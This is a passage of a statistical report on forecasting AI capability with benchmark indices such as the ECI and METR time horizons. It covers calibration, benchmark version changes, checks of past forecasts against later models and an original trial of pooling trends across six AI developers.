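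They then added two assumptions. The first is a strict rule that a domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as its members. The second is a flexible prior that each release in a line of AI models, such as OpenAI's main GPT models or Anthropic's Claude Opus models, is likely to be better than the one before. The expected gain grows with the time between releases, so a developer doesn't get extra credit for splitting one year's progress into many small updates. A release's estimated ability can still be lower than its predecessor's if its scores are clearly worse.

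Suppose, with invented numbers on the one-dimensional ECI scale, that a developer's previous AI model scored 150 with a standard error of 1 point, and that the prior for the next release is a gain of 5 points with a standard deviation of 3. Before any tests of the new release, the best guess is 155, with a variance of 1 + 9 = 10. A few early benchmark results then put it at 165, with a standard error of 4 points (a variance of 16). The new release's own results get a weight of 10/26, or 38 percent, so the combined estimate is about 159 with a standard error of 2.5. Including the previous release therefore reduces the standard error by more than a third. But if the new release really is 15 points better, the estimate includes only 9 points of that gain until more results arrive.

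This works like the life expectancy model's random walk, where each step starts from the last, but the extra information comes mainly from a developer's own earlier and later releases instead of from its rivals. A developer with only one release has no earlier release to draw on, although its forecast would benefit most from pooling.

With the assumption about human ordering alone, the runs still split between two solutions. Adding the link between releases made them agree on one set of axes. The two assumptions also improved predictions. In a test that left out one score at a time, the final version beat the version without them by 107 points on a predictive scale (standard error 18) and the one-dimensional index by about 1,000 points (standard error 33).

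The 107 points are good evidence that the two assumptions help together, but they don't show how much the link between releases contributes. Leaving out single scores is also an easier test than forecasting, because when the left-out score belongs to an AI model from 2024, the fit still includes that model's other results and those of its successors. The researchers list a test on an older snapshot of the data as future work.

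Eight benchmarks define the Legacy QA axis most clearly, and nobody has run them on AI models released after the middle of 2024. The estimates for newer models on this axis therefore come entirely from the prior, through the gains it expects between releases. The researchers left the axis out of their forecasts for this reason. A hierarchical model of developers would similarly produce a plausible trend and interval for a developer with almost no scores, and a reader could not tell from the numbers how little data they rested on.

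### Intervals that look too wide

The researchers also ran the usual calibration check on the four-axis index. The observed scores clustered around the middle percentiles of the predicted distributions instead of spreading evenly, so the intervals contained too many of the scores. The researchers concluded that the index's intervals are too wide.

That conclusion may not hold for new scores. The researchers describe the check as one on observed scores, and if the model was fitted to those scores, we should expect clustering. Suppose a test-taker's six scores effectively determine two free parameters, because the priors largely fix the rest. In an ordinary regression, the six scores would then lie closer to the fitted values than new scores would, and 80 percent intervals that were calibrated for new scores would contain about 93 percent of the scores used in the fit. Narrowing the intervals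 until they contained 80 percent of those scores would make them too narrow for new ones.

The intervals also leave out an important source of uncertainty. Even with both assumptions, the ten runs of the final version produced two different answers that fit the scores equally well. Six runs gave one answer, and the other four placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI models differently on the Agentic Capabilities axis. In those four runs, the human groups were 2.7 units lower on average.

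This changes the forecasts a great deal. For each simulated set of abilities, the researchers track the best AI model to date and extrapolate from that record's growth over the last 18 months. With the six-run answer, AI models pass a committee of domain experts on agentic tasks by the middle of 2027. With the four-run answer, they pass every human group much sooner. The headline intervals use only the six runs, so they don't include the possibility that the four-run answer is right. An index's intervals can therefore be wide enough for individual test scores but too narrow for the date when AI models reach a human level.

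### When the scale changes

A forecast interval for a score also depends on the score meaning the same thing when the outcome arrives, and test suites change. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon suite with version 1.1, and Costa's audit compared seven AI models that had results on both. If the revision had raised or lowered every time horizon by the same percentage, a line relating the logarithms of the two sets of results would have a slope of 1. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95 percent interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one of the seven models gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

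The new version therefore stretches the scale. Two AI models whose time horizons differed by a factor of 2 on the old version differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A trend that doubled every six months would appear to double every five months, even if the AI models hadn't changed. The estimate is rough, partly because Costa's method treats the old results as exact.

Suppose a forecaster using the old version expected four doublings over two years, with an 80 percent interval from 3.2 to 4.8 that was perfectly calibrated for that version. If testers measure the outcome on the new version, and the two versions agree at the starting point, the average result is 4.8 doublings. The interval's coverage falls from 80 percent to 47 percent, and nearly all the misses are above the interval. The error grows with the horizon because the stretch applies to every doubling. Data from more developers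 would not reduce the error, because it affects all developers in the same direction. A forecaster could easily mistake this error for a real acceleration.

Once someone has estimated the link between the versions, multiplying the forecast and its interval by 1.206 puts them on the new scale. The uncertainty in the slope also has to be added to the interval, but in this example that widens it by only about 7 percent. Estimating the link well is harder. With seven AI models, Costa's test could reliably detect a stretch only if it was about 25 percent or more. Detecting a stretch of 10 percent would take about 31 AI models with results on both versions, or fewer if the testers chose models that covered a wider range of capability.

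Links between different tests are even less certain. Costa compared six AI models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 with scores in log-odds, 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with logarithms of the percentages. Whether the new test spreads the models further apart than the old one depends on how the analyst expresses the scores.

The ECI puts old and new benchmarks on one scale instead of linking them directly, but that scale also changes. The index includes the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks. When an AI model has scores on both, Epoch AI uses only the score on the corrected version. The index can therefore connect the two versions only indirectly, through other benchmarks.

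The index's two reference points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are always 20 points apart, so new results for either can also shift the other scores. If those results made the gap between them 10 percent larger on the underlying scale, Epoch AI's conversion would shrink all other distances. An AI model at 170 would drop to about 168, and a developer's rate of 15 points a year would drop to 13.6. A fair held-out test therefore has to compare the forecast and the outcome on the same version of the index.

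Using several measures offers less protection than it seems to, because so much of the evidence comes from one source. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the results are no more diverse than if they had come equally from two sources, and in fact slightly less so. Costa selected the AI models and results for the audit, so these shares don't describe the whole field. The ECI is not fully independent of METR either, since time horizons are one of its 59 benchmarks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the acceleration in both measures in 2024 might come from a shared measurement problem. If so, their agreement would not confirm that progress sped up.

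All 52 METR results depend on the same collection of tasks and the same estimates of how long they take people. Where METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the time, and Barry's analysis suggests that a fifth of those estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. An overestimated task raises the time horizon of every AI model that can solve it. A few tasks can also matter a lot for one AI model. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few research engineering tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.)

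METR calculates the uncertainty of each AI model's time horizon separately, so its published intervals do not show how correlated the errors are across models. A forecaster who pools over developers as if the errors were independent will be too confident about the general level of the scores. Testing the same models on a separately built set of tasks would show how large the shared error is. Costa recommends that several laboratories run such replications and that testers remeasure a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a benchmark changes. Open-weight models remain usable after their developers stop offering them, so the panel would continue to link old and new versions of a test.

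## Forecasts of the AI frontier checked against later models

Several published forecasts of AI capability are now old enough to check against later AI models. They extrapolate the frontier, and none applies partial pooling to separate developers, but the comparison still shows how far such forecasts miss and in which direction.

### From release dates to benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Two of them predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve, one from the model's release date and the other from the computing power used to train it. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. One such measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose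 the better of two AI models' answers. The other is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the variation between AI models.

The researchers sorted 38 AI models by release date into four groups. They used each method to forecast the second, third and fourth groups, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for record-setting AI models on six benchmarks.

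| Route to the benchmark score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Some of the test windows were only two months long and contained few record-setting models, so the ranking is uncertain. The test also measured only the error of the central forecasts, so it does not show whether the intervals had the right coverage.

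For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo ratings from dates and then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, because nearly all frontier models have Elo ratings and most developers no longer publish their computing power. They forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Expected date of a high score (95% interval) |
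|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | 1, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The first two rows are for agents whose supporting software had been tuned for the best results. For agents with simple tools, the forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was only 54 percent. When the researchers were writing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already showed this gap, scoring about 33 percent with their simple tools and 62 percent with the best public ones.

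The best results developers had announced on SWE-Bench Verified by January 2026 were slightly above 80 percent. Anthropic, for example, reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast of 87 percent was therefore about 6 points too high, which is within the typical error of the back-test. The overestimate is a little surprising, because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, since they had fitted almost all of them to AI models from before the reasoning era.

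Flaws in SWE-Bench Verified may explain the overshoot. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value because AI models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The forecasters' S-curve assumed that a perfect score was possible. If faulty tests make the highest achievable score lower, the date at which scores pass 90 percent depends partly on how many tests are faulty. The RE-Bench interval spans almost eight years, so hardly any outcome could contradict it.

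### Fourteen points a year

The ECI has no maximum score. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of AI models that set a record on the index when they came out. The line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year. The line for other models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises by 6 points a year.

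The reasoning trend line is based on 13 records, of which OpenAI set ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. It therefore mostly describes OpenAI, though it nominally covers the whole frontier.

Epoch AI also published a 90 percent interval for the next record at each date. It starts from 500 versions of the index, each fitted to a resampled set of benchmark results. In each version *d*, Epoch AI fits a new trend line with intercept $a_d$ and slope $b_d$, and measures the standard deviation $s_d$ of the records around that line. The chance that a record at date *t* is below *x* is then the average over all versions:

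$$F(x\mid t)=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{d=1}^{500}F_{\nu_d}\!\left(\frac{x-a_d-b_d\,t}{s_d}\right)$$

$F_{\nu_d}$ is the cumulative *t*-distribution, which allows for $s_d$ coming from only a few records. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the average, so it covers both the uncertainty in the benchmarks' measurement of each AI model and the scatter of records around a trend.

Most of the width of Epoch AI's interval comes from uncertainty in the measurements. The 13 published scores lie close to their fitted line, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around it. An ordinary regression on those scores alone gives an interval for early November 2026 of roughly 165.4 to 170.4. Epoch AI's interval is nearly twice as wide, at 164.4 to 173.9.

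The formula leaves out a smaller source of error, the uncertainty in a slope estimated from 13 scattered records. This uncertainty would remain even if every score were exact, and it affects forecasts more the further they are from the data. By a rough calculation, including it would widen the November interval by about 4 percent.

The interval also includes some impossible values. On 3 September its lower end was 162.0, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 162.5.

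### The records of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it scored 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it later that month, and Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes the two as the top AI models on the index.

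The trend line was at 167.9 on the release date, so the central forecast was about 6 points below the published score of 174. That score is rounded and could be anything from 173.5 to 174.5, so the interval may or may not have contained the exact value. The interval's upper end was 173.9 on 9 November, interpolated between Epoch AI's weekly values, and had risen to 174.1 three days later.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 174 in November was at the 95th percentile of Epoch AI's forecast for that month, which originally implied a one-in-twenty chance of a score at least that high. The chance had risen to roughly one in eight after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September, inside the interval for that month. Any later record had to beat 169, which ruled out more than half of the November distribution. GPT-6.2 Astra adds little further evidence against the interval, since the two models came out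 within weeks of each other and probably benefited from many of the same advances.

The forecast and the outcome also come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI downloaded the data for its trend on 1 September, and results added since then may have shifted the old scores. Scores published in earlier news reports show how large such shifts can be. The news site ProPakistani reported the scores of two AI models in June, and the newsletter Smol AI reported a third model's score in July.

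| AI model | Earlier score | Score on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 (June) | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 (June) | 162.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 159 (July) | 161.6 |

All three scores rose by about 2 points within three months. If the top of the scale rose by another 2 points between September and November, Claude Fable 5.2 would have scored about 172 on the version used for the forecast, well inside the interval. If the top of the scale fell, the forecast clearly missed. Refitting the trend to the same 13 AI models on the November version of the index would show whether the forecast missed.

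### An interval from before September 2024

Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had changed the pace when it fitted its trend. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would not have known this, and would have had five records, from GPT-4 (126.2) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0). On the September 2026 scores, an ordinary regression through those five gives a rise of 2.3 points a year. Its 90 percent interval for August 2025 runs from 126 to 137, but GPT-5, released that month, scored 150.

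All 13 of the reasoning records fall above the same regression's intervals. Adding one AI model changes that result. Meta released LLaMA-65B, which scores 109.7, less than three weeks before GPT-4. With LLaMA-65B as the first record, the slope rises to 9.3 points a year and the 90 percent intervals contain all 13 outcomes, but they are very wide. The interval for August 2025 runs from 120 to 160. Coverage depends this heavily on the starting point because there are so few records, and neither set of intervals would have been much use.

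This sensitivity may explain why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used an earlier version of the index and a different set of AI models, found that a forecast from September 2024 would have been only slightly too low over the following year.

Extrapolation works much better when the pace stays the same. A line through the seven reasoning records up to October 2025 gives 90 percent intervals that contain all of the next six records, with a largest error of 3.2 points. This result covers eight months of steady progress, and an analyst who tested a method only on those months would conclude that its intervals were fine, or even too wide. All these calculations use the index as it stood in September 2026, so the forecasts look more accurate than they would in a real test.

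The time horizon shows a similar break. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted a trend to METR's results for frontier models released before February 2025 and compared it with results for later models. All eight later models had longer time horizons than the trend predicted, and the median ratio of actual to predicted was 3.6. The eight misses may all reflect one acceleration, so they may be weaker evidence against the trend's accuracy than eight independent misses would be.

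*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulated data to test how quickly a forecaster could detect a change of pace. With realistic noise, its method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. On the real data, the method put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, so the data support an acceleration in 2024 better than they support any particular cause. Forecasters also risked a false alarm in the autumn of 2026, because the two high scores they saw, 169 and 174, could have been the start of a faster trend or ordinary scatter.

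Pooling across developers could not have predicted the break, because no developer's scores showed it before September 2024. It might have helped in the months afterwards, since other developers followed OpenAI at different times. DeepSeek's best score rose from 133.1 in December 2024 to 139.7 in January 2025, when it released its first reasoning model. Anthropic's rose from 134.3 in October 2024 to 141.8 in February 2025. A forecaster who took OpenAI's jump as a sign that its rivals would soon improve similarly could have anticipated both gains.

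A hierarchical model that gives each developer one constant rate would have extracted much less information from the jump. It would have treated part of the jump as noise and part as a sign that OpenAI is a fast developer, and raised the forecasts for the others only slightly. To use the information properly, the model would need to include changes of pace that spread from one developer to the next.

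### The shape of the curve

The forecasts so far have assumed a straight line, either in ECI points or in the logarithm of the time horizon. A straight line in the logarithm means exponential growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* considers four trends: a straight line; a quadratic curve, on which growth keeps accelerating; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and an S-shaped curve that levels off. The table shows when the 50 percent time horizon would pass two thresholds under three of these trends.

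| Trend | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The levelling curve almost never reaches either threshold. Each interval is conditional on its own curve being right, so none shows the full uncertainty. Averaging the four forecasts, weighted by how well they fit, would give a wider interval, but because the fits are nearly equal, the result would depend largely on the forecaster's prior opinion about the curves. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data contained no information about that date, so the estimate stayed at its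 prior value.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a slowdown fits the data at least as well as exponential growth does. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

On Ge and colleagues' chosen measure, the S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the S-curve, because they fitted it to minimize squared errors in the time horizon itself. Those errors depend almost entirely on the latest and most capable AI models. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives equal weight to proportional errors for old and new models. Both curves were also scored on the data used to fit them.

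Later AI models have ruled out the simple S-curve, which reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it must level off below five hours. Malo and colleagues report a time horizon of 17.4 hours for an AI model released in April 2026. METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, but no plausible measurement error would bring this one below five.

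Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful version, in which the time horizon *h* depends on two S-curves:

$$h(t)=\gamma_1\,b(t)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\,r(t)\bigr]$$

Here *b* is the ability of the underlying AI model, *r* is the quality of its reasoning, and the two constants set the scale. The first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and Ge and colleagues expected the second to do so in June 2026. They prove that multiplying several S-curves with staggered inflection points produces what looks like exponential growth until the last one levels off. On this view, a long exponential trend comes from a series of breakthroughs and ends when they stop.

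This version gave nearly the same forecasts as METR's trend until July 2026 and then predicted a plateau. It put reasoning at half its final level in June, so the time horizon could at most roughly double after that, apart from small further gains from the underlying AI models. Extending GPT-5's result at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months gives about 7 hours for July 2026, so the plateau would be somewhere below 14 hours. By November, the best AI models had reached a time horizon of about a working week.

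Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and their framework can explain continued progress as the result of another breakthrough. But if forecasters can add a new S-curve whenever progress continues, they can use the framework to predict a slowdown only if they already know that no breakthrough is coming.

The exponential forecast did well over the same months. Malo and colleagues extended the trend since 2023, in which the time horizon doubled every 129 days, and predicted that it would reach a 40-hour working week around December 2026. Their slower trend, fitted to data since 2019, gave a date of November 2027. The prediction from the faster trend was right to within about a month.

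The results from later AI models rule out an early plateau, but they don't show whether growth will stay exponential, accelerate or eventually level off. The accelerating curves also predict rapid growth through 2026, and the three forecasts in the table differ mainly in later years. A levelling curve with a ceiling of several weeks would also fit the results up to November.

### Why other developers cannot show what comes next

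Demographers can avoid this problem. Men live about 20 years longer in Japan than in Madagascar, so Japan's data already cover the part of the curve that Madagascar has yet to reach.

AI developers are much closer together. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 155.2 and 162.5. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so it covers that range in about six months. Forecasters can therefore use the leader's history as a guide to roughly the next half-year of the curve for the other developers, but they have no such guide for the leader.

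Combining the eight series would give a better estimate of the recent pace and of how much scores scatter. It would not help much in choosing between a straight line and an S-curve that bends at 180, because no developer has scored near 180. A hierarchical model would still produce a forecast for that range, but the forecast would depend on the curve the analyst had chosen, and all the developers would share the error if that choice was wrong.

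Even the followers might get no warning from the leader, because a slowdown in AI could depend on the date rather than the level a series has reached. If a shortage of chips or electricity slowed progress, it would probably slow all developers at about the same time, whatever their scores.

### Human forecasters

People can consider information that trend lines don't include, such as plans for new data centres or unpublished results. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), scored 18 months of AI forecasts by several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly.

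Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also forecast too low, despite being more optimistic than most. He predicted a score of 32 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI models reached 94 percent by September.

Some of Todd's miss may come from a change in the test. The original FrontierMath had so many faulty problems that a score of 94 percent would have been nearly impossible. If his forecast was for that version, the equivalent outcome would be about 54 percent, which is still far above 32 percent.

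The groups' errors are also far from independent. Faster progress than expected pushes up benchmark scores and revenue together, so 18 months of forecasts on many questions may contain only one or two independent surprises. That is too little evidence to justify adding a fixed correction to the next round of forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of more people wouldn't have removed the error, because nearly all the forecasters were wrong in the same direction.

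## A trial of pooling on six AI developers

Nobody appears to have published a forecast that pools across AI developers, so the trial in this section is an original calculation. It uses the ECI scores that Epoch AI published from data of 1 September 2026. An imagined forecaster on 31 January 2026 predicts the best score that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba will each have reached by 13 August 2026, the date of the latest release in the table.

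For each developer, the fit uses only releases from January 2025 to January 2026 that scored higher than all of the developer's earlier releases. This excludes OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, because o1 had already scored higher in December 2024. That leaves 24 records.

| Developer | Records in the fitting period |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 147.1 (April), o3-pro 147.5 (June), GPT-5 150.0 (August), GPT-5 Pro 150.3 (October), GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 (December) |
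| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 141.8 (February), Opus 4 143.0 (May), Opus 4.1 144.4 (August), Sonnet 4.5 146.9 (September), Opus 4.5 150.0 (November) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 136.2 (January), 2.5 Pro 144.6 (March), updated 2.5 Pro 145.8 (June), 3 Pro 153.1 (November) |
| xAI | Grok 3 139.1 (April), Grok-3 mini 141.0 (June), Grok 4 146.9 (July) |
| DeepSeek | R1 139.7 (January), updated R1 142.0 (May), V3.2-Exp 145.0 (September), V3.2 146.5 (December) |
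| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max 133.4 (January), Qwen3-235B 139.6 (April), Qwen3-235B Thinking 144.8 (July) |

### Three ways to fit the slopes

All three methods forecast with a straight line through a developer's average date and average score, and they differ only in the slope. The forecast is $\bar y_j+b\,h_j$, where $\bar y_j$ is developer *j*'s average score, $b$ is the slope and $h_j$ is the number of years from the developer's average date to 13 August 2026.

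With separate slopes, each developer gets its own least-squares slope $b_j$. With a common slope, all six get

$$b=\frac{\sum_j S_j\,b_j}{\sum_j S_j},\qquad S_j=\sum_i (t_{ji}-\bar t_j)^2$$

where $t_{ji}$ is the date of developer *j*'s record *i*, in years. $S_j$ is large when a developer has many records spread over a long time, so DeepSeek supplies 28 percent of the common slope and xAI only 2 percent. The levels stay separate, so this is complete pooling of the rate of progress and no pooling of the starting point.

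Partial pooling uses the shrinkage formula from the start of the report, with a sampling variance of $v_j=s^2/S_j$. Here $s$ is the typical distance of a record from its developer's own line, which comes to 1.7 points over all six. To estimate τ, the calculation looks for the value at which the slopes are as scattered as noise and real differences together should make them:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{6}\frac{(b_j-\mu)^2}{v_j+\tau^2}=5$$

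The group mean μ is the average of the slopes, each weighted by $1/(v_j+\tau^2)$. The solution is τ = 5.0 and μ = 14.5, both in points a year.

| Developer | Own slope (standard error) | Weight on own slope | Partially pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.6 (3.2) | 0.71 | 12.4 |
| Anthropic | 10.6 (2.8) | 0.76 | 11.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 18.7 (2.7) | 0.77 | 17.7 |
| xAI | 24.3 (8.9) | 0.24 | 16.9 |
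| DeepSeek | 7.9 (2.5) | 0.80 | 9.2 |
| Alibaba | 23.0 (4.8) | 0.53 | 18.9 |

The common slope is 13.2 points a year.

The choice of slope changes Alibaba's forecast by up to 12.7 points. Alibaba's three records have an average score of 139.3 and an average date in late April 2025, 1.30 years before the target date. Its own slope adds 29.8 points, for a forecast of 169.1. The common slope adds 17.1, for 156.4, and the partially pooled slope adds 24.6, for 163.8. The actual score was 156.4.

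The 80 percent interval extends either side of the forecast by

$$q\,\sqrt{s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n_j}\right)+h_j^2\,V_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of records and $V_j$ is the variance of the slope. The multiplier $q$ comes from the *t*-distribution and grows when few data are available to estimate $s$. With separate slopes, each developer has only its own scatter to go on. The other two methods estimate one scatter for all six. For partial pooling, $V_j$ is $B_jv_j$ plus an allowance for the uncertain group mean, but nothing for the uncertainty about τ.

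### Forecasts and outcomes

| Developer | Separate slopes | Common slope | Partial pooling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.7 ± 4.5 | 163.3 ± 3.8 | 162.5 ± 4.6 | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | 156.5 ± 3.8 | 159.2 ± 3.9 | 157.5 ± 4.4 | 162.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 167.6 ± 10.9 | 160.9 ± 4.2 | 166.4 ± 4.8 | 157.1 |
| xAI | 171.3 ± 68.8 | 158.1 ± 4.2 | 162.4 ± 8.2 | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | 151.9 ± 1.1 | 157.6 ± 4.0 | 153.3 ± 4.3 | 155.2 |
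| Alibaba | 169.1 ± 3.9 | 156.4 ± 4.4 | 163.8 ± 7.0 | 156.4 |
| Average error | 7.9 | 2.2 | 5.1 | |
| Outcomes inside | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | |
| Interval score | 53 | 8 | 20 | |

(The interval score is the average width plus ten times the distance of any miss from the interval, so lower is better.)

Fitting each developer alone gave intervals whose widths are close to meaningless, because they depend on how straight a handful of points happen to look. xAI's three records don't fall close to a line, so its interval runs from 103 to 240. DeepSeek's four records lie almost exactly on a line, so its interval is only 2.1 points wide. That is too narrow for a forecast more than six months ahead, since Epoch AI's uncertainty about the existing score of DeepSeek-V3.2 already implies an 80 percent interval about 2.3 points wide.

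One fix is to keep the separate slopes and pool only the scatter, which the demographic studies did not try. The intervals then look reasonable, with half-widths from 4.5 to 14.6 points, and the interval score improves from 53 to 33. But they contain only two of the six outcomes, one fewer than before, because the outcome for xAI is now just outside its interval. Wider intervals accounted for most of the improvement in coverage for men's life expectancy, but here the main problem was where the intervals were centred. The forecast for Alibaba was 13 points too high, and no interval of sensible width around it would have contained the outcome.

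The common slope did much better. Its intervals covered all six outcomes, although six are too few to conclude much from this. Giving each developer its own level also helped. A single line through all 24 records, ignoring which developer each record came from, gives every developer a forecast of 161.6 and has an average error of 3.8 points.

Partial pooling's average error fell between those of no pooling and complete pooling, and its intervals contained only three outcomes. Alibaba's outcome fell just outside its interval, and allowing for the uncertainty about τ might have widened the interval enough to include it. Google DeepMind's outcome fell well outside its interval.

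None of the methods' central forecasts ranked the right developer first. Separate slopes put xAI first, partial pooling put Google DeepMind first and the common slope put OpenAI first, but Anthropic led in August by less than a point. If the forecast errors are treated as independent, the common-slope forecasts gave Anthropic roughly a one-in-six chance of finishing ahead of OpenAI, so the result was not very surprising.

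### Why the estimated spread was too large

Partial pooling should have been able to match the common slope, since a τ of zero produces complete pooling, but the data were evidence for a τ above zero. If all six true rates had been equal, the fitted slopes would have differed this much only about one time in twenty, so a forecaster in January could reasonably have thought the developers were improving at different speeds.

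The differences in slope did not persist. Between their last record in the fitting period and 13 August, the three developers with the steepest fitted slopes gained 8.4 (xAI), 11.1 (Alibaba) and 5.5 (Google DeepMind) points a year. The three with the flattest slopes gained 9.9 (OpenAI), 17.4 (Anthropic) and 12.5 (DeepSeek). Across all six, the correlation between the fitted slope and the later rate was −0.55. Some reversal is to be expected, because a lucky score at the end of the fitting period both steepens the line and leaves less room for a later gain. But a method that gave weights of 0.7 to 0.8 to most developers' own slopes was bound to lose accuracy.

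Part of the explanation is that fitting a straight line turns a one-off gain into a permanent rate. By Epoch AI's classification, Alibaba's first record is a model from before its switch to reasoning models, and its other two came after. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had all switched by their first record in the fitting period, so Alibaba's slope includes the gain from switching, unlike theirs. Google DeepMind's slope is also steeper because its series starts with a model from its smaller Flash line and continues with the larger Pro models. The developers did improve at these different speeds in 2025, but the differences reflected when their gains came.

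The sampling variances have a technical problem too. The formula $v_j=s^2/S_j$ assumes that records scatter independently around a fixed line. If progress is a random walk, as in the demographic and technology cost models, a developer that gets ahead of its line stays ahead, and a fitted slope is much less certain than the formula implies. The slope then depends only on the first and last records, and its variance is

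$$v_j=\frac{K^2}{T_j}$$

where $T_j$ is the number of years between those two records and $K$ is the volatility over one year. The 18 gains between successive records give a $K$ of 8.5 points. The standard error of OpenAI's slope rises from 3.2 to 10.5 points a year, and the estimate of τ falls from 5.0 to zero. So the same 24 numbers support either fairly light pooling or complete pooling, depending on an assumption about the errors that nobody can check with three to five records per developer.

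Even the estimate of zero for τ depends heavily on xAI. Without xAI, the estimate is about 2.8. xAI accounts for about 70 percent of the squared error behind $K$, mostly because it released Grok-3 mini and Grok 4 only 15 days apart, with scores that differ by nearly 6 points. The two models are different sizes, so this gap is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

The random walk starts from each developer's latest record, which may be a lucky one, and adds a common gain of 15.4 points a year. Five of its six forecasts were too high, and its average error was 4.4 points, twice that of the common slope with levels averaged over the whole period. Both methods pool the slope completely, but they set the starting level differently. How the statistical model set that level mattered about as much as how it pooled the slope.

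Fixing τ at 2 in the original calculation would have reduced partial pooling's average error from 5.1 to 2.9 points. A forecaster could have justified that value with a prior that favours small differences between developers. But the slopes alone are compatible with any τ from about 1.4 to 16, and the lower error proves nothing because 2 was chosen after the outcomes were known.

### The target date

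The common slope's good result also depends partly on the date being forecast. On 12 August, Google DeepMind's best score was 154.6, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rose to 157.1 the next day with Gemini 3.7 Flash. A forecast for 12 August would have missed Google DeepMind's score by 6.3 points, and the common-slope intervals would have contained five outcomes instead of six.

This is a general problem with fitting lines to records. The line estimates how high a new record will be on the day it comes out. Between records, a developer's best score stays the same while the line keeps rising, so the forecast tends to be too high. On 13 August, the six developers' latest records were 32 days old on average, and the common slope rises 1.1 points in that time. The six common-slope forecasts were also 1.1 points too high on average. The bias would probably have been larger if there had not been three releases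 in the preceding two days. A proper forecast would model the timing of releases as well as their scores.

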